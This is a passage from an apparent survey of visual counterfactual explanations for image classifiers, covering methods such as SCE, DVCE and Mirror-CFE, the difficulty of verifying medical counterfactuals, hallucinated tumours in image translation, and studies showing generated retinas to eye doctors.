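The test also gets harder as the number of changes grows, because each combination needs its own image and ten changes have 1,024 combinations. If the changes are in different places, copying back the original pixels is enough to separate them, and Sobieski and colleagues can confine an edit to a region that contains only the factor of interest. But hair colour and hairstyle occupy the same pixels, so separating them takes another edit by a generator, which may introduce other changes.

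*V-CECE* (2025) starts with a list of edits to named concepts, which a ready-made diffusion model then draws. It uses the classifier's response to the resulting images to find differences in how the classifier and people interpret them. The viewer at least knows which changes were intended, although the diffusion model may have made others.

### Images with known factors

Testing one change at a time is easy if a program draws the images, because the program can redraw any image with only one factor changed. *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on artificial images that their labels describe completely. It criticises the usual comparisons on CelebA because the labels there leave out much of what is in a face, and some, such as "Attractive", are subjective.

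Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, drew two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are each made of eight blocks and differ in the position of one pair of legs. They made the animal's colour a clue to its class when the legs were ambiguous. The shape of the blocks also tended to vary with the legs, but it gave no extra information in the ambiguous cases. Background colour was unrelated to the class.

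They then trained a classifier and changed one factor at a time. Changing the legs flipped its answer in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. The background flips had no consistent direction. Changes in the background explained less than 1% of the variation in the score's response, compared with 93% for the legs, 75% for colour and 31% for shape. So an irrelevant change can flip the answer for an image that is already close to the boundary. The test with A and B therefore needs many images to support a general conclusion about a classifier.

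Bender and colleagues' pictures of squares vary in four factors: the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The correct label depends on the square, but the background's brightness correlates with the label in the training data. Because the background covers far more pixels, the classifier learns to rely on its brightness instead. A faithful counterfactual should therefore change the background.

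To measure this, they divide how often the background changes in the counterfactuals by how often it really dominates the classifier's decision. SCE, their own method, scored 103.9%, meaning that the background changed slightly more often than it should have. ACE scored 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. DiME had flipped 31.9% of the images, all without the feature that the classifier mainly used. (ACE's score covers only the few images that it flipped.)

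They also planted a copyright tag on smiling faces and used each method's counterfactuals to repair the classifier. Retraining with SCE's images removed 69.6% of the errors, compared with 37.8% for ACE's, 8.3% for FastDiME's and 3.0% for DiME's. With a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, the figures fell to 30.9%, 16.0%, 0.2% and −0.4%.

A successful repair is good evidence that some of the images varied the tag, since a classifier would not learn to ignore a tag from images in which only the generator's own additions varied. But repair tests the images as a collection, and a collection can be useful even if most of its images are poor explanations. On the squares, Bender and Morik removed 82.6% of the errors with counterfactuals, although only 17.5% of those counterfactuals flipped both the classifier and an imitation of it.

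### Swapping the classifier for a random one

If the classifier determines what the counterfactual looks like, swapping in a different classifier should change the picture, and using one with random weights should produce nothing meaningful. Shih, Tien and Karnin's GAN, described earlier, failed a test of this kind.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tested DVCE on six trained classifiers and an untrained one with random weights. The test used 50 photographs from each of six classes, with a similar target for each class, such as leopard for cheetah. The random network never assigned an altered image to the target class, but five of the trained classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of the images DVCE made for the random network to that class. This suggests that some of these images had gained features of the target class without any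 help from the classifier that DVCE was supposed to explain.

The cause was the second, robust classifier that DVCE uses to clean up the gradient. Väth and colleagues kept each step within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient, but the robust classifier could still contribute a perpendicular component of up to half the step's length. When the explained classifier's gradient was random, that component was the only meaningful part of the step. When they removed the robust classifier, the other classifiers recognised the target in at most about 4% of the images generated for the random network.

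The same change affected AlexNet, an older trained network. With the robust classifier's help, 99% of AlexNet's counterfactuals reached the target class, and the other trained classifiers in the comparison assigned 32% to 43% of them to that class. Without it, 98% still reached the target class, but the other classifiers assigned only 3% to 10% of them to it. Väth and colleagues conclude that the robust classifier is critical for avoiding adversarial examples. The result also means that most of what made these pictures look like leopards to other classifiers came from the robust classifier, which was not the network being explained.

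As a simple fix, they recommend discarding every image that the classifier being explained doesn't assign to the target class. That would remove all of the random network's images but keep 99% of AlexNet's, including whatever the robust classifier added to them.

### SCE and the smoothed copy of the classifier

The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) addresses a different weakness of the gradient. Even among realistic images, a classifier's score can rise and fall sharply over tiny distances, so a search that follows the gradient may find an adversarial example or get stuck. Bender and colleagues therefore train a surrogate, a copy of the classifier whose score changes more gradually.

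The surrogate learns to reproduce the original's outputs on altered training images. Some of these images contain adversarial changes, and others are blends of two images (MixUp). Label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% certainty with a slightly lower one, discourages extreme confidence. The surrogate also uses smoother functions between its layers.

To make a counterfactual, SCE repeats these steps:

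1. It adds noise to the current image, removes it with a diffusion model, and calculates the surrogate's gradient through the denoising.
2. It changes the image in the direction that lowers the score of the original class.
3. It undoes any change in areas that earlier counterfactuals for the same image have already used.
4. It restores the original pixels wherever the change is small.
5. It runs the original classifier, and stops if the answer has changed.

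The third step is a lock that forces the counterfactuals to differ. If the first removes a bow tie, the second must leave the bow tie in place and change the prediction another way, such as by removing a hat. For one smiling face, one SCE counterfactual reduced the smile score by covering the smile with heavy make-up, and another did so by outlining the face in black without changing the smile. On the squares, replacing the locks with random variation cut the diversity score from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain from repair fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%.

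Locks partly replace the A and B test. If the classifier's answer changes while the bow tie stays in place, removing the bow tie wasn't necessary for the change. But locks don't separate two changes that appear together in one counterfactual, and they work well only for features in different places. Bender and Morik add that SCE has difficulty making more than two counterfactuals per image because it runs out of areas to change.

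The result reflects both the surrogate and the original classifier. The search stops when the original's prediction changes, so the change of class is a fact about the original. But the surrogate determines the route, and there are usually many routes across the boundary. Suppose the original has a narrow fault, where one small mark in a corner flips its prediction. Training on adversarial changes may remove that fault from the surrogate, and SCE would then lead the viewer to the hat and never to the mark. For an auditor, this could be a serious omission. Following the original's gradient instead worked worse on the squares, where SCE flipped only 2% of the images.

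A smoother gradient makes adversarial changes less likely, but it can't stop a diffusion model from adding lipstick to a smile, so the objection about the generator remains. SCE relies on restoring pixels to prevent such additions, and this has the same limits as other masks.

Bender and Morik's own method depends on a surrogate even more. It approximates the classifier by a linear score w · z on the features z of a large pretrained model, then moves the features along one direction v until that score has exactly the opposite sign:

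z′ = z − 2 · (w · z) / (w · v) · v

If the score is 1 and w · v is also 1, the features move by 2 units along v. If the score hardly depends on v, so that w · v is only 0.01, they move by 200 units. The formula can thus reverse the surrogate's answer by greatly exaggerating a feature that barely affects the surrogate's score, and it includes no check on the original classifier.

### SCE-LITE-HQ

SCE needs a diffusion model trained on the right kind of image. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, replace it with ready-made generators, using Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs. Their method keeps the smoothed surrogate and the locks, but searches in the generator's latent space and uses a one-step estimate of the clean image. It can produce counterfactuals of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. (The printed formula for the lock seems to have its inequality the wrong way round: it would protect the untouched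 areas and leave the used ones open.)

A ready-made generator may weaken the objection in one respect. If the classifier and the generator learn from the same photographs, and nearly all the blond people in them are women, both may link blond hair with women. A counterfactual then can't show which of them made the face more feminine. Stable Diffusion learned from a much broader collection, but it has its own associations, which are harder to find.

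Zeid and Bender's high-resolution counterfactual for "blond" also changes the eyes, and they write that the method has identified blue eyes as a confounding attribute, one that is highly correlated with blond hair. But the generator could have learned that correlation as easily as the classifier, so the image alone can't show which of them caused the eyes to change. Changing only the eyes and running the classifier again would give much better evidence of whether the classifier uses them.

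On the hair-colour task, 44.4% of the flips found with the original classifier's gradient also worked on a smoothed copy of the classifier, compared with 86.7% of those found with the surrogate's gradient. This comparison favours the surrogate, because the smoothed copy was trained in much the same way. SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over several noisy versions of the image, provides fairer evidence. It reached 80.0% without a surrogate, so most of the improvement probably does come from smoothing.

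The SCE-LITE-HQ paper also planted a link between gender and hair colour, then used each method to repair the classifier. SCE-LITE-HQ removed 21.6% of the errors, SCE 15.0% and DiME 21.7%. Only 19.5% of DiME's flips worked on the smoothed copy, compared with 100% for SCE-LITE-HQ, yet DiME repaired the classifier just as well, so the two checks evidently measure different things.

### Mirror-CFE

Chowdhury and colleagues make a version of the objection themselves. They argue that methods with a separate encoder and generator neglect the features and decision boundaries that the classifier has learned. Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the classifier's own features z, the list of numbers that its last layer turns into class scores. Because that layer is linear, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the method treats it as a mirror. If w is the difference between the weights of the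 target class and the original class, and b the difference between their constant terms, the features of the counterfactual are

z_k = z − 2k · (w · z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

The features are unchanged at k = 0, lie on the boundary at k = 0.5, and are the mirror image of the originals at k = 1. The paper's version of the formula is correct only if w has length 1. In the earlier example with two features, w is (2, 1), b is −4, and the point (1, 1) has a score of −1. The boundary point is (1.4, 1.2), and the mirror image is (1.8, 1.4), with a score of +1. Any k above 0.5 gives a counterfactual, and raising k gradually gives an animation. With more than two classes, a third class may have the highest score at the mirror point, so the program searches for a nearby point that swaps the two scores.

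So far no generator is involved, but the result is a list of features, not an image. To make it visible, Mirror-CFE trains a decoder to turn the features into an image. A discriminator pushes the decoder towards realistic images, as in a GAN, and other losses penalize the decoder when the classifier doesn't compute the intended features and probabilities from the generated image.

When Chowdhury and colleagues also penalised the pixel distance from the original, the decoder began to produce adversarial examples. They replaced that penalty with a "triangulation" loss, which encourages relative distances in pixels to match those in feature space. If the counterfactual's features are twice as far from those of a real target image as from the original's, the decoded image should also be about twice as far in pixels from the target image as from the original. On pictures of clothing, the loss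 had a modest effect. At the mirror point, 96.0% of the images were still in the target class after blurring, compared with 92.1% without the loss, but validity before blurring was slightly lower (94.9% against 97.1%).

For larger images, the classifier's final features don't contain enough detail, so the generated images came out blurry or artificial. The decoder therefore also receives information from the classifier's earlier layers, and a mask limits where it can change the original.

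Mirror-CFE chooses features without the generator, but its generator, a decoder, still draws the image. Many different images can have nearly the same features, and the decoder's training influences which one the viewer sees. On three datasets, the classifier's actual probabilities differed from the intended ones by an average of only 0.014 to 0.024, so the classifier responds to the images as planned. This can't show that every visible change was needed, because an addition that the classifier's features don't register wouldn't affect the probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues report these figures only for their own method, since the other methods don't set intended features in advance.

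In one Mirror-CFE example, the classifier mistook a chequered coat for a shirt, and the counterfactual for "coat" removed the checks. Many shirts in the training data are chequered, so the classifier may well have relied on the pattern. But the decoder learned from the same data, and may have removed the checks because coats in that data are usually plain.

### Can people find the features that matter?

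Sixt and colleagues tested this with 240 people recruited online, in three groups of 80. One group saw counterfactuals of the block animals, in rows that changed gradually from one class to the other. The second saw ordinary images of the animals, sorted by the classifier's score. The third saw regions that the classifier associated with automatically discovered concepts. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers left 192 participants.

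| Correct answers | Counterfactuals | Sorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The concept group got 32.2% right, worse than guessing. Counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour bias, but they also led more people to believe, wrongly, that the background mattered.

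The counterfactuals had changed the background slightly. Of the participants who saw them, 21 mentioned the change, and 12 of those concluded that the background was relevant. A separate network measured the average change in the background at 0.045, compared with 0.662 for the legs.

Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network as the classifier. They moved its features towards the other class and ran the same network backwards to get the image, so no separate generator could have altered the result. Even so, a feature that had no consistent effect on the score changed enough to mislead people.

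The larger changes could also mislead viewers who took the most visible changes for the most important ones. Block shape changed by 0.624 on average, almost as much as the legs, and colour by 0.440. But when Sixt and colleagues altered one factor at a time, the classifier responded more strongly to colour than to shape.

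## Why medical counterfactuals are hard to verify

Sixt and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because they had drawn the block animals and knew which factors mattered. Patients' scans come with no such answer key. Suppose a classifier finds fluid around a patient's lungs, and a generator returns the same X-ray without the fluid. A doctor might take the new image to support any of three claims:

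- The classifier no longer finds fluid. Anyone who can run the classifier on the new image can check this.
- The image looks like a real X-ray. Radiologists can judge this, preferably without knowing which images are real.
- This patient's X-ray would have looked like that without the fluid. Nobody can check this directly, because the patient did have fluid that day, and nobody can repeat the X-ray with only that fact changed.

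In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for microscope images of tissue. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted feature changes the model's prediction, and "causability" if it fits established medical knowledge and helps a pathologist. They note that an explanation can have one without the other. An explanation with both can still be wrong about the patient.

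### An image that passes two tests and is still wrong

Fluid on an X-ray hides the part of the lung behind it. Suppose a patient has a small tumour there. To remove the fluid, the generator fills the area with clear lung, because most lungs have no tumour. The classifier labels the new image "no fluid", and a radiologist sees nothing odd, since many people have X-rays like it. But without the fluid, this patient's X-ray would have shown the tumour. A better generator wouldn't help if the original X-ray contains no trace of the tumour.

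The problem remains even if nothing is hidden. Suppose healthy hearts are 12 or 14 cm wide, equally often, and diseased hearts are 16 or 18 cm wide, equally often. The disease might add 4 cm to every heart, or it might widen 12 cm hearts to 18 cm and 14 cm hearts to 16 cm. Both accounts predict the same widths among healthy people and among sick people, so one scan per person can't distinguish them, however many people are scanned. Yet for a patient with an 18 cm heart, the first account gives a healthy width of 14 cm and the second gives 12 cm.

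The general problem is that several models may be able to generate the same data, and the data alone can't identify the true causal one (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*).

### What makes medical images harder than faces

Researchers need doctors to judge medical counterfactuals, because few people can tell whether a faint line on an X-ray is the edge of a collapsed lung or a fold of skin. Online volunteers can judge counterfactuals of faces and birds, since almost anyone can tell whether, for example, a smile looks right.

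The finding that decides a diagnosis can also be tiny. *MedGAN* (2018) notes that small structures can significantly alter the diagnostic information in a scan. A spot of 5 by 5 pixels covers 0.05% of a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray. If a generator erases the spot by changing each of its pixels by 0.3, the average pixel difference across the image is only 0.00015, far smaller than the difference produced by the invisible haze described earlier.

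Diseases also occur together with devices, other diseases and old age, and Fathi, Kumar and colleagues warn in *DeCoDEx* (2024) that classifiers tend to use these as shortcuts. If a counterfactual is meant to support a claim about the patient, it is hard to decide which of these should change along with the disease. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), researchers changed a patient's age in an image generator's text prompt, and the fluid around the lungs changed too, although nobody had told the generator that the two were related. This change may be correct if ageing causes fluid to collect, but it is a mistake if the older patients in the training data had more fluid for some other reason, and the image looks the same either way.

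The labels are also unreliable. According to *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), the labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large collections of chest X-rays, come from software that extracts them from written reports. If a radiologist didn't mention a small amount of fluid, the X-ray may get the wrong label. Both the generator and any network that checks its images may then learn the same errors.

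Many medical datasets are also small, and Xing and colleagues point out that privacy rules make them hard to combine. In a small dataset, sick and healthy patients may differ in ways unrelated to disease. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* used a dataset in which most of the viral pneumonia scans came from children and infants, and most of the healthy scans came from adults. A generator that learns to turn the pneumonia scans into healthy ones could learn to make children look older. The paper acknowledges that the age difference breaks its assumption that the groups differ only in disease.

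### Generators that add and remove tumours

A generator can also invent or erase signs of disease. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed this with models that translate one type of brain MRI into another. The translated scan should show the same brain, including any tumour. The paper used synthetic scans in matching pairs, so the correct translation of each scan was known.

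CycleGAN learns to translate images from one type to another using unpaired examples. Its discriminator compares translated scans with real scans of the target type. If the real scans are all healthy, a tumour shows that a scan was translated, so the generator learns to remove tumours. If they all contain tumours, it learns to add them. CycleGAN also has to translate each image back into the original, which should discourage it from discarding a tumour. But a generator can hide the information needed to reconstruct the original inside the translated image. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes this behaviour.

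Cohen, Luck and Honari trained CycleGAN 11 times, raising the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new scans, 53% of which had tumours, and ran a separate classifier on the results. The classifier found tumours in more of the translated scans as the share of target scans with tumours rose. It was only 80% accurate, so the proportions are approximate, but tumours visibly appear and disappear in the example images.

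Cohen, Luck and Honari repeated the experiment with two models that learn from matched pairs. A conditional GAN gave more stable results, but its errors still varied with the share of tumours. In some images, the tumour shrank or grew even though the classifier's answer stayed correct. A network trained only to minimise the pixel difference from the correct scan had the least bias, but it failed on tumours if its training data contained none. They recommended that doctors not interpret translated scans without proper tools to verify them, but did not object to using such scans to train other models.

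A counterfactual generator is supposed to remove one finding, but its training can push it just as strongly to remove others. If its target images all come from healthy people, they show no disease at all, so when the generator removes fluid from an X-ray, it may also remove an unrelated nodule.

GANs can also produce round blobs unrelated to the training labels. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* warns that these can resemble clots or tumours. A main reason it gives for using a latent diffusion model is that such models rarely produce them.

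### FID and the Fréchet radiomic distance

The same paper shows how little FID can establish about a medical counterfactual. It reports two FID scores measured against real healthy X-rays, one for the diseased originals and one for the "healthy" versions made from them.

| Disease | Diseased originals (FID) | Generated "healthy" versions (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 46.9 | 60.6 |
| Viral pneumonia | 97.6 | 110.7 |
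| COVID-19 | 38.2 | 45.1 |

In all three groups, the generated images are further from real healthy X-rays than the diseased originals are. The paper still calls the scores good, because a generator with no medical training can have an FID of 275. The lungs may look healthier, and slight changes to the texture of the whole image may have raised the distance. FID can't distinguish this from a failure to remove the disease.

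FID takes its features from a network trained on everyday photographs, which may miss what matters in a scan. *M3-Score* (2026) cites an experiment in which a GAN trained on simulated medical images got good FID scores but failed to reproduce statistics of individual images that matter for judging their quality. Training the network on scans instead can reverse how FID ranks generators. *medigan* (2022), a paper on a library of medical image generators, compares FIDs computed with the usual network and with one trained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. One generator scored 80.5 with the usual network and 6.2 with the medical one, while another scored 221.3 and 1.8.

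Networks trained on medical images don't necessarily give better measures of generated medical images than networks trained on everyday photographs. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) found that distances computed with photograph-trained networks ranked generators much as experts did, while those computed with networks trained on RadImageNet were volatile and disagreed with the experts. On one set of chest X-rays, the photograph-based distances ranked four generators in exactly the same order as the radiologists did. The evidence for individual networks is weaker. The best network's correlation with human ratings was only 0.475 (p = 0.064), though the paper calls it significant.

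*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) keeps the Fréchet formula but replaces the network's features with radiomic ones, which are measurements with fixed definitions, such as the spread of brightness or the coarseness of the texture. These measurements don't depend on what a network learned from photographs, and a person can check which ones differ between two sets of scans.

But like FID, this distance compares two sets of images, so it would stay the same if every patient received another patient's counterfactual.

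### Substitutes for the missing scan

The closest substitute for the missing scan is another scan of the same patient. If a patient had a clear X-ray in January and fluid around the lungs in March, a researcher can use the generator to remove the fluid from the March X-ray and compare the result with the January one. Such pairs could also answer the question about heart widths, because they would show which healthy hearts became the widest.

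But the January X-ray shows what the patient looked like in January, not what they would have looked like in March without the fluid. By March, the patient may have lost weight, had an operation or developed another disease. They may also have stood for one X-ray and lain down for the other. Comparing two X-rays taken while the patient was healthy would show how much difference to expect from such causes, but this isn't possible for people who have only been scanned when ill.

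Simulated images avoid these problems because the program that drew them can also draw the correct counterfactual, but real bodies may not follow the program's rules. A causal counterfactual also has to preserve the many details of a patient's scan that no list of attributes includes. This is the hardest part of the task, and some simulations leave it out. Monteiro and colleagues, for example, used 480,000 pictures of coloured 3D shapes in which six attributes, such as size and wall colour, determine the whole image. A model can draw the right counterfactual from the six new values without looking at the original.

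If doctors have outlined a tumour, researchers can check whether the generator changed only the outlined area. This doesn't show whether the new tissue is right, and the area outside the outline may also need to change. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* gives the example of a brain tumour that pushes the surrounding tissue aside. Earlier methods replace the tumour with healthy-looking tissue but leave the tissue around it displaced. The result would pass the check, even though that tissue would not be displaced without the tumour.

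Researchers can also measure a structure's size, such as the width of the heart, and check that it changes as intended. A project on heart ultrasound aimed to show the same heart with a different ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. RSIP Vision's *MICCAI 2022 Daily* (2022) reports that the team had no real videos of the altered hearts for comparison and instead trained the generator using two neural networks that scored the quantities it was supposed to get right. Such checks can miss errors in anything they don't measure, and once researchers have used a check to train the generator, a good score on it is no longer independent evidence.

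### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Monteiro and colleagues propose checking whether a model's answers obey three rules that hold in every causal model, which needs no real counterfactual. Let x be the scan, and let p be the facts assumed to affect it directly, such as the patient's age and whether there is fluid. Let p* be the new values of these facts, and f(x, p, p*) the image that the model returns. The rules are

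composition: f(x, p, p) = x

reversibility: f(f(x, p, p*), p*, p) = x

effectiveness: the facts visible in f(x, p, p*) are p*

If an X-ray shows a 60-year-old with fluid, composition means that asking for "60 years old, with fluid" returns the original image. Reversibility means that removing the fluid and then putting it back also returns the original. Effectiveness means that asking for "no fluid" produces an image without fluid. Composition and reversibility errors are distances between images, so 0 is perfect. To measure effectiveness, Monteiro and colleagues train a separate network, called a pseudo-oracle, for each fact.

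Coloured handwritten digits illustrate the measures. A model that always returns the original image scores a perfect 0 for composition and reversibility, but when the requested change is to a different digit, its output shows the right one only 10.5% of the time, which is about chance. An autoencoder that draws a new image from the requested facts alone, without using the original, gets the digit right 97.1% of the time, but its composition error is 19.0. With its encoder restored, the same autoencoder reaches 98.7% and an error of 6.0. Running it ten times in a row with no change requested raises the error to 17.4, close to the 19.0 it had without the original, so by then almost everything particular to the original is lost.

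A model can therefore do well on one rule by sacrificing another. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the measures can't show which of two models is better unless one scores better on all three. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test of composition that compares changing several facts one by one with changing them all at once. For example, ageing a patient and then adding fluid should give the same image as making both changes at once.

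A reversibility test can give a bad model a high score. Suppose an X-ray shows a small tumour, and the model adds fluid that covers it completely. When the model removes the fluid, it can restore the tumour only if it left a faint trace of it in the intermediate image, as CycleGAN can. A perfect score would then indicate hidden information. Monteiro and colleagues say that this form of the rule applies only if the true process can be inverted, and that this is usually hard to establish.

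Effectiveness scores depend on the pseudo-oracles, which may learn shortcuts themselves. When each digit in the training data tended to have its own colour, the digit oracle's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the data to weaken the link between digit and colour raised it to 96.7%. The ranking of the models changed only slightly even with the worse oracles, which suggests that the scores can still be used to compare models.

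Researchers routinely use these measures when they have no true counterfactual, as Xing and colleagues did for chest X-rays. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems stating that the three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. But a perfect score only shows that the answers fit some causal model, which need not be the true one. Both accounts of the heart disease satisfy all three properties. One changes the heart's width from 18 cm to 14 cm and back, the other changes it to 12 cm and back, and both new widths are healthy.

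### Attribute amplification

A generator can also exaggerate attributes it was not asked to change. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, found this in a causal model of chest X-rays. In this model, a patient's sex, race and fluid around the lungs are independent, so changing one should not affect the others.

The cause was a training step that researchers had added to improve effectiveness, because without it the model often failed to change the disease when asked. In this step, networks trained to recognise each fact classify the counterfactuals, and the model learns to produce images that make those networks as certain as possible of every fact, including those that should stay the same. Suppose a patient has a little fluid, and the network gives the real X-ray a 65% probability of fluid. If someone asks only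 for a change of race, training still pushes the probability of fluid towards 100%, so the patient looks sicker in the generated image.

Xia and colleagues replace the target of 100% with the network's prediction for the real X-ray, in this case 65%. They use these targets, which they call soft labels, only for attributes that the request should not affect. The table shows how well the networks recognise such attributes, measured by AUC, the probability (in per cent) that a network ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it. The scores should match those for real X-rays.

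| Fact changed | Fact that should stay the same | Real X-rays | Original training step | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Fluid | 94.2 | 97.8 | 94.5 |
| Race | Fluid | 94.2 | 96.4 | 94.3 |
| Sex | Race | 93.8 | 97.1 | 93.3 |
| Fluid | Race | 93.8 | 97.3 | 93.8 |

With the original step, the networks recognise the unchanged facts more easily in the counterfactuals than in real X-rays. A higher score is therefore worse here, although it would count as a success on the usual effectiveness test.

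Xia and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training networks on counterfactuals and testing them on real X-rays. When the original step changed the patients' sex, a network trained on real X-rays scored 99.8 at recognising the new sex. But a network trained on those counterfactuals scored only 79.6 on real X-rays, compared with 99.6 for one trained on real images. Soft labels raised the 79.6 to 90.0. They protect only the facts on the list, so the model could still alter a nodule that isn't listed.

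Diffusion models can exaggerate attributes for a different reason. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) traces the problem to the usual practice of using a single number to set how strongly all the requested attributes steer the image. Raising this number to make a change in disease visible also exaggerates the signs of age and sex. The paper instead sets a separate strength for each group of attributes, following the assumed causal graph, and reports fewer unwanted changes in both everyday and medical images.

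### Known effects in digits and a proxy for X-rays

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) tests what causal assumptions add by comparing three ways of deciding which facts change together. The deterministic method changes only the requested fact. The undirected method also changes any fact associated with it. The causal method changes the requested fact and any facts it affects, according to a causal graph drawn up beforehand.

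The researchers first tested the methods on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits for which they could specify how the digit, stroke thickness, brightness and colours influenced one another. Because they knew the true effects, they could calculate how probable each result was. The causal method was the best or close to the best throughout. The deterministic method failed to pass on the effects of a change, and the undirected method wrongly altered causes when only an effect should have changed. When the researchers reversed the arrows in the causal method's graph, it did only as well as the worse of the other two methods in each test.

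Nobody knows the true causal effects in the CheXpert chest X-rays. Ibrahim and colleagues assumed that age causes fluid around the lungs, and that age and fluid both reduce lung volume. Patients with fluid were older on average (63.1 years versus 58.7), but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove that age causes fluid.

Their proxy measure infers the changed fact from its effect on the image. Suppose someone changes a patient's age from 40 to 70. One network estimates the probability of fluid in the new image. A second network, trained on the data, estimates the patient's age from that probability alone. If it returns 62, the error is 8 years. If the generator had left the fluid as it was, the second network would return something near 40, and the error would be about 30 years. For facts that should stay the same, the researchers measured how much they changed.

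| Fact changed | What the score measures (lower is better) | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Error in age inferred from fluid, in years | 23.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Age | Error in age inferred from lung volume, in years | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Fluid | Unwanted change in age, in years | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Lung volume | Unwanted change in age, in years | 3.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
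| Lung volume | Unwanted changes in the presence of fluid | 32% | 56% | 31% |

The pattern matches the one for the digits, where Ibrahim and colleagues say they also checked the proxy against the true effects. But for X-rays, the proxy gives better scores to images that reproduce the association between age and fluid in the data, whether or not age causes fluid. This is why the undirected method does as well as the causal one in the first row. Only the graph determines which changes count as unwanted.

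The error of 8.3 years is also surprisingly small, given that the average ages of patients with and without fluid differ by only 4.4 years. The network that estimates the probability of fluid takes the whole image as input, so its estimate may also reflect other signs of age.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues used the images to train classifiers. They selected training X-rays so that fluid was more common in one sex, then added generated images to restore the balance. Averaged over all their settings, the classifier's AUC on unbiased X-rays rose from 78.9 without generated images to 79.8 with deterministic counterfactuals, 81.5 with undirected ones and 81.7 with causal ones. Images generated from scratch, which don't show any real patient, did slightly better, at 80.7, 82.2 and 82.3 respectively. The undirected counterfactuals helped almost as much as the causal ones despite much larger unwanted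 changes in age, so a set of counterfactuals can improve a classifier without being right about the patients it depicts.

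## Studies that showed medical counterfactuals to doctors and lay readers

Several teams have shown medical counterfactuals to people, mainly eye doctors, radiologists and volunteers recruited online. The task determines what such a study can establish. Asking people to pick out the generated image tests realism, while asking them to predict the classifier's answers tests whether they understand it. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare the accuracy of people's diagnoses with and without it. Most studies so far tested realism or asked people for their impressions.

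### Eye doctors and generated retinas

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, tested the realism of counterfactuals made from photographs of the retina. Their classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They made the counterfactuals with a diffusion model guided, as in DVCE, by the gradients of this classifier and an adversarially robust one. The diffusion model added lesions to images of healthy retinas and removed them from images of diseased ones.

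Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, looked at sets of three images of the same class, two real photographs and one counterfactual. They had up to 20 seconds per set to pick the counterfactual. They were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with the one third expected from guessing. They could find artefacts in counterfactuals from an older method that has no generator, which the ophthalmologists identified 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%.

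If people recognise a share s of the counterfactuals and guess the rest, they are right in s + (1 − s)/3 of cases. A success rate of 36.3% then means they recognised about 4% of the counterfactuals, and the top of the confidence interval corresponds to about 12%.

The method did worse on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists beat chance for all four classes. They picked out 66.7% of the scans that the program had changed from diseased to healthy, which corresponds to recognising half of them and guessing the rest. The program had filled the cavities left by disease with normal-looking tissue, but it had not restored the thickness of the retina, which doctors also check. AI researchers missed more of the OCT counterfactuals, so an image can pass as real because the judges don't know what to look for.

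In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals for retinopathy serious enough to refer the patient to a specialist. Their grades matched the target class for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals. Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the changes are clinically meaningful. But the test was small, and if accuracy on real photographs is taken as 81%, the reported confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 64% to 88% on the counterfactuals.

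The researchers also selected the images. Before the first test, they dropped counterfactuals that the classifier didn't assign to the target class and those made from images it had misclassified. For the second test, they used only counterfactuals that more than five participants had taken for real in the first. The 78% is therefore a result for the method's best images rather than typical ones.

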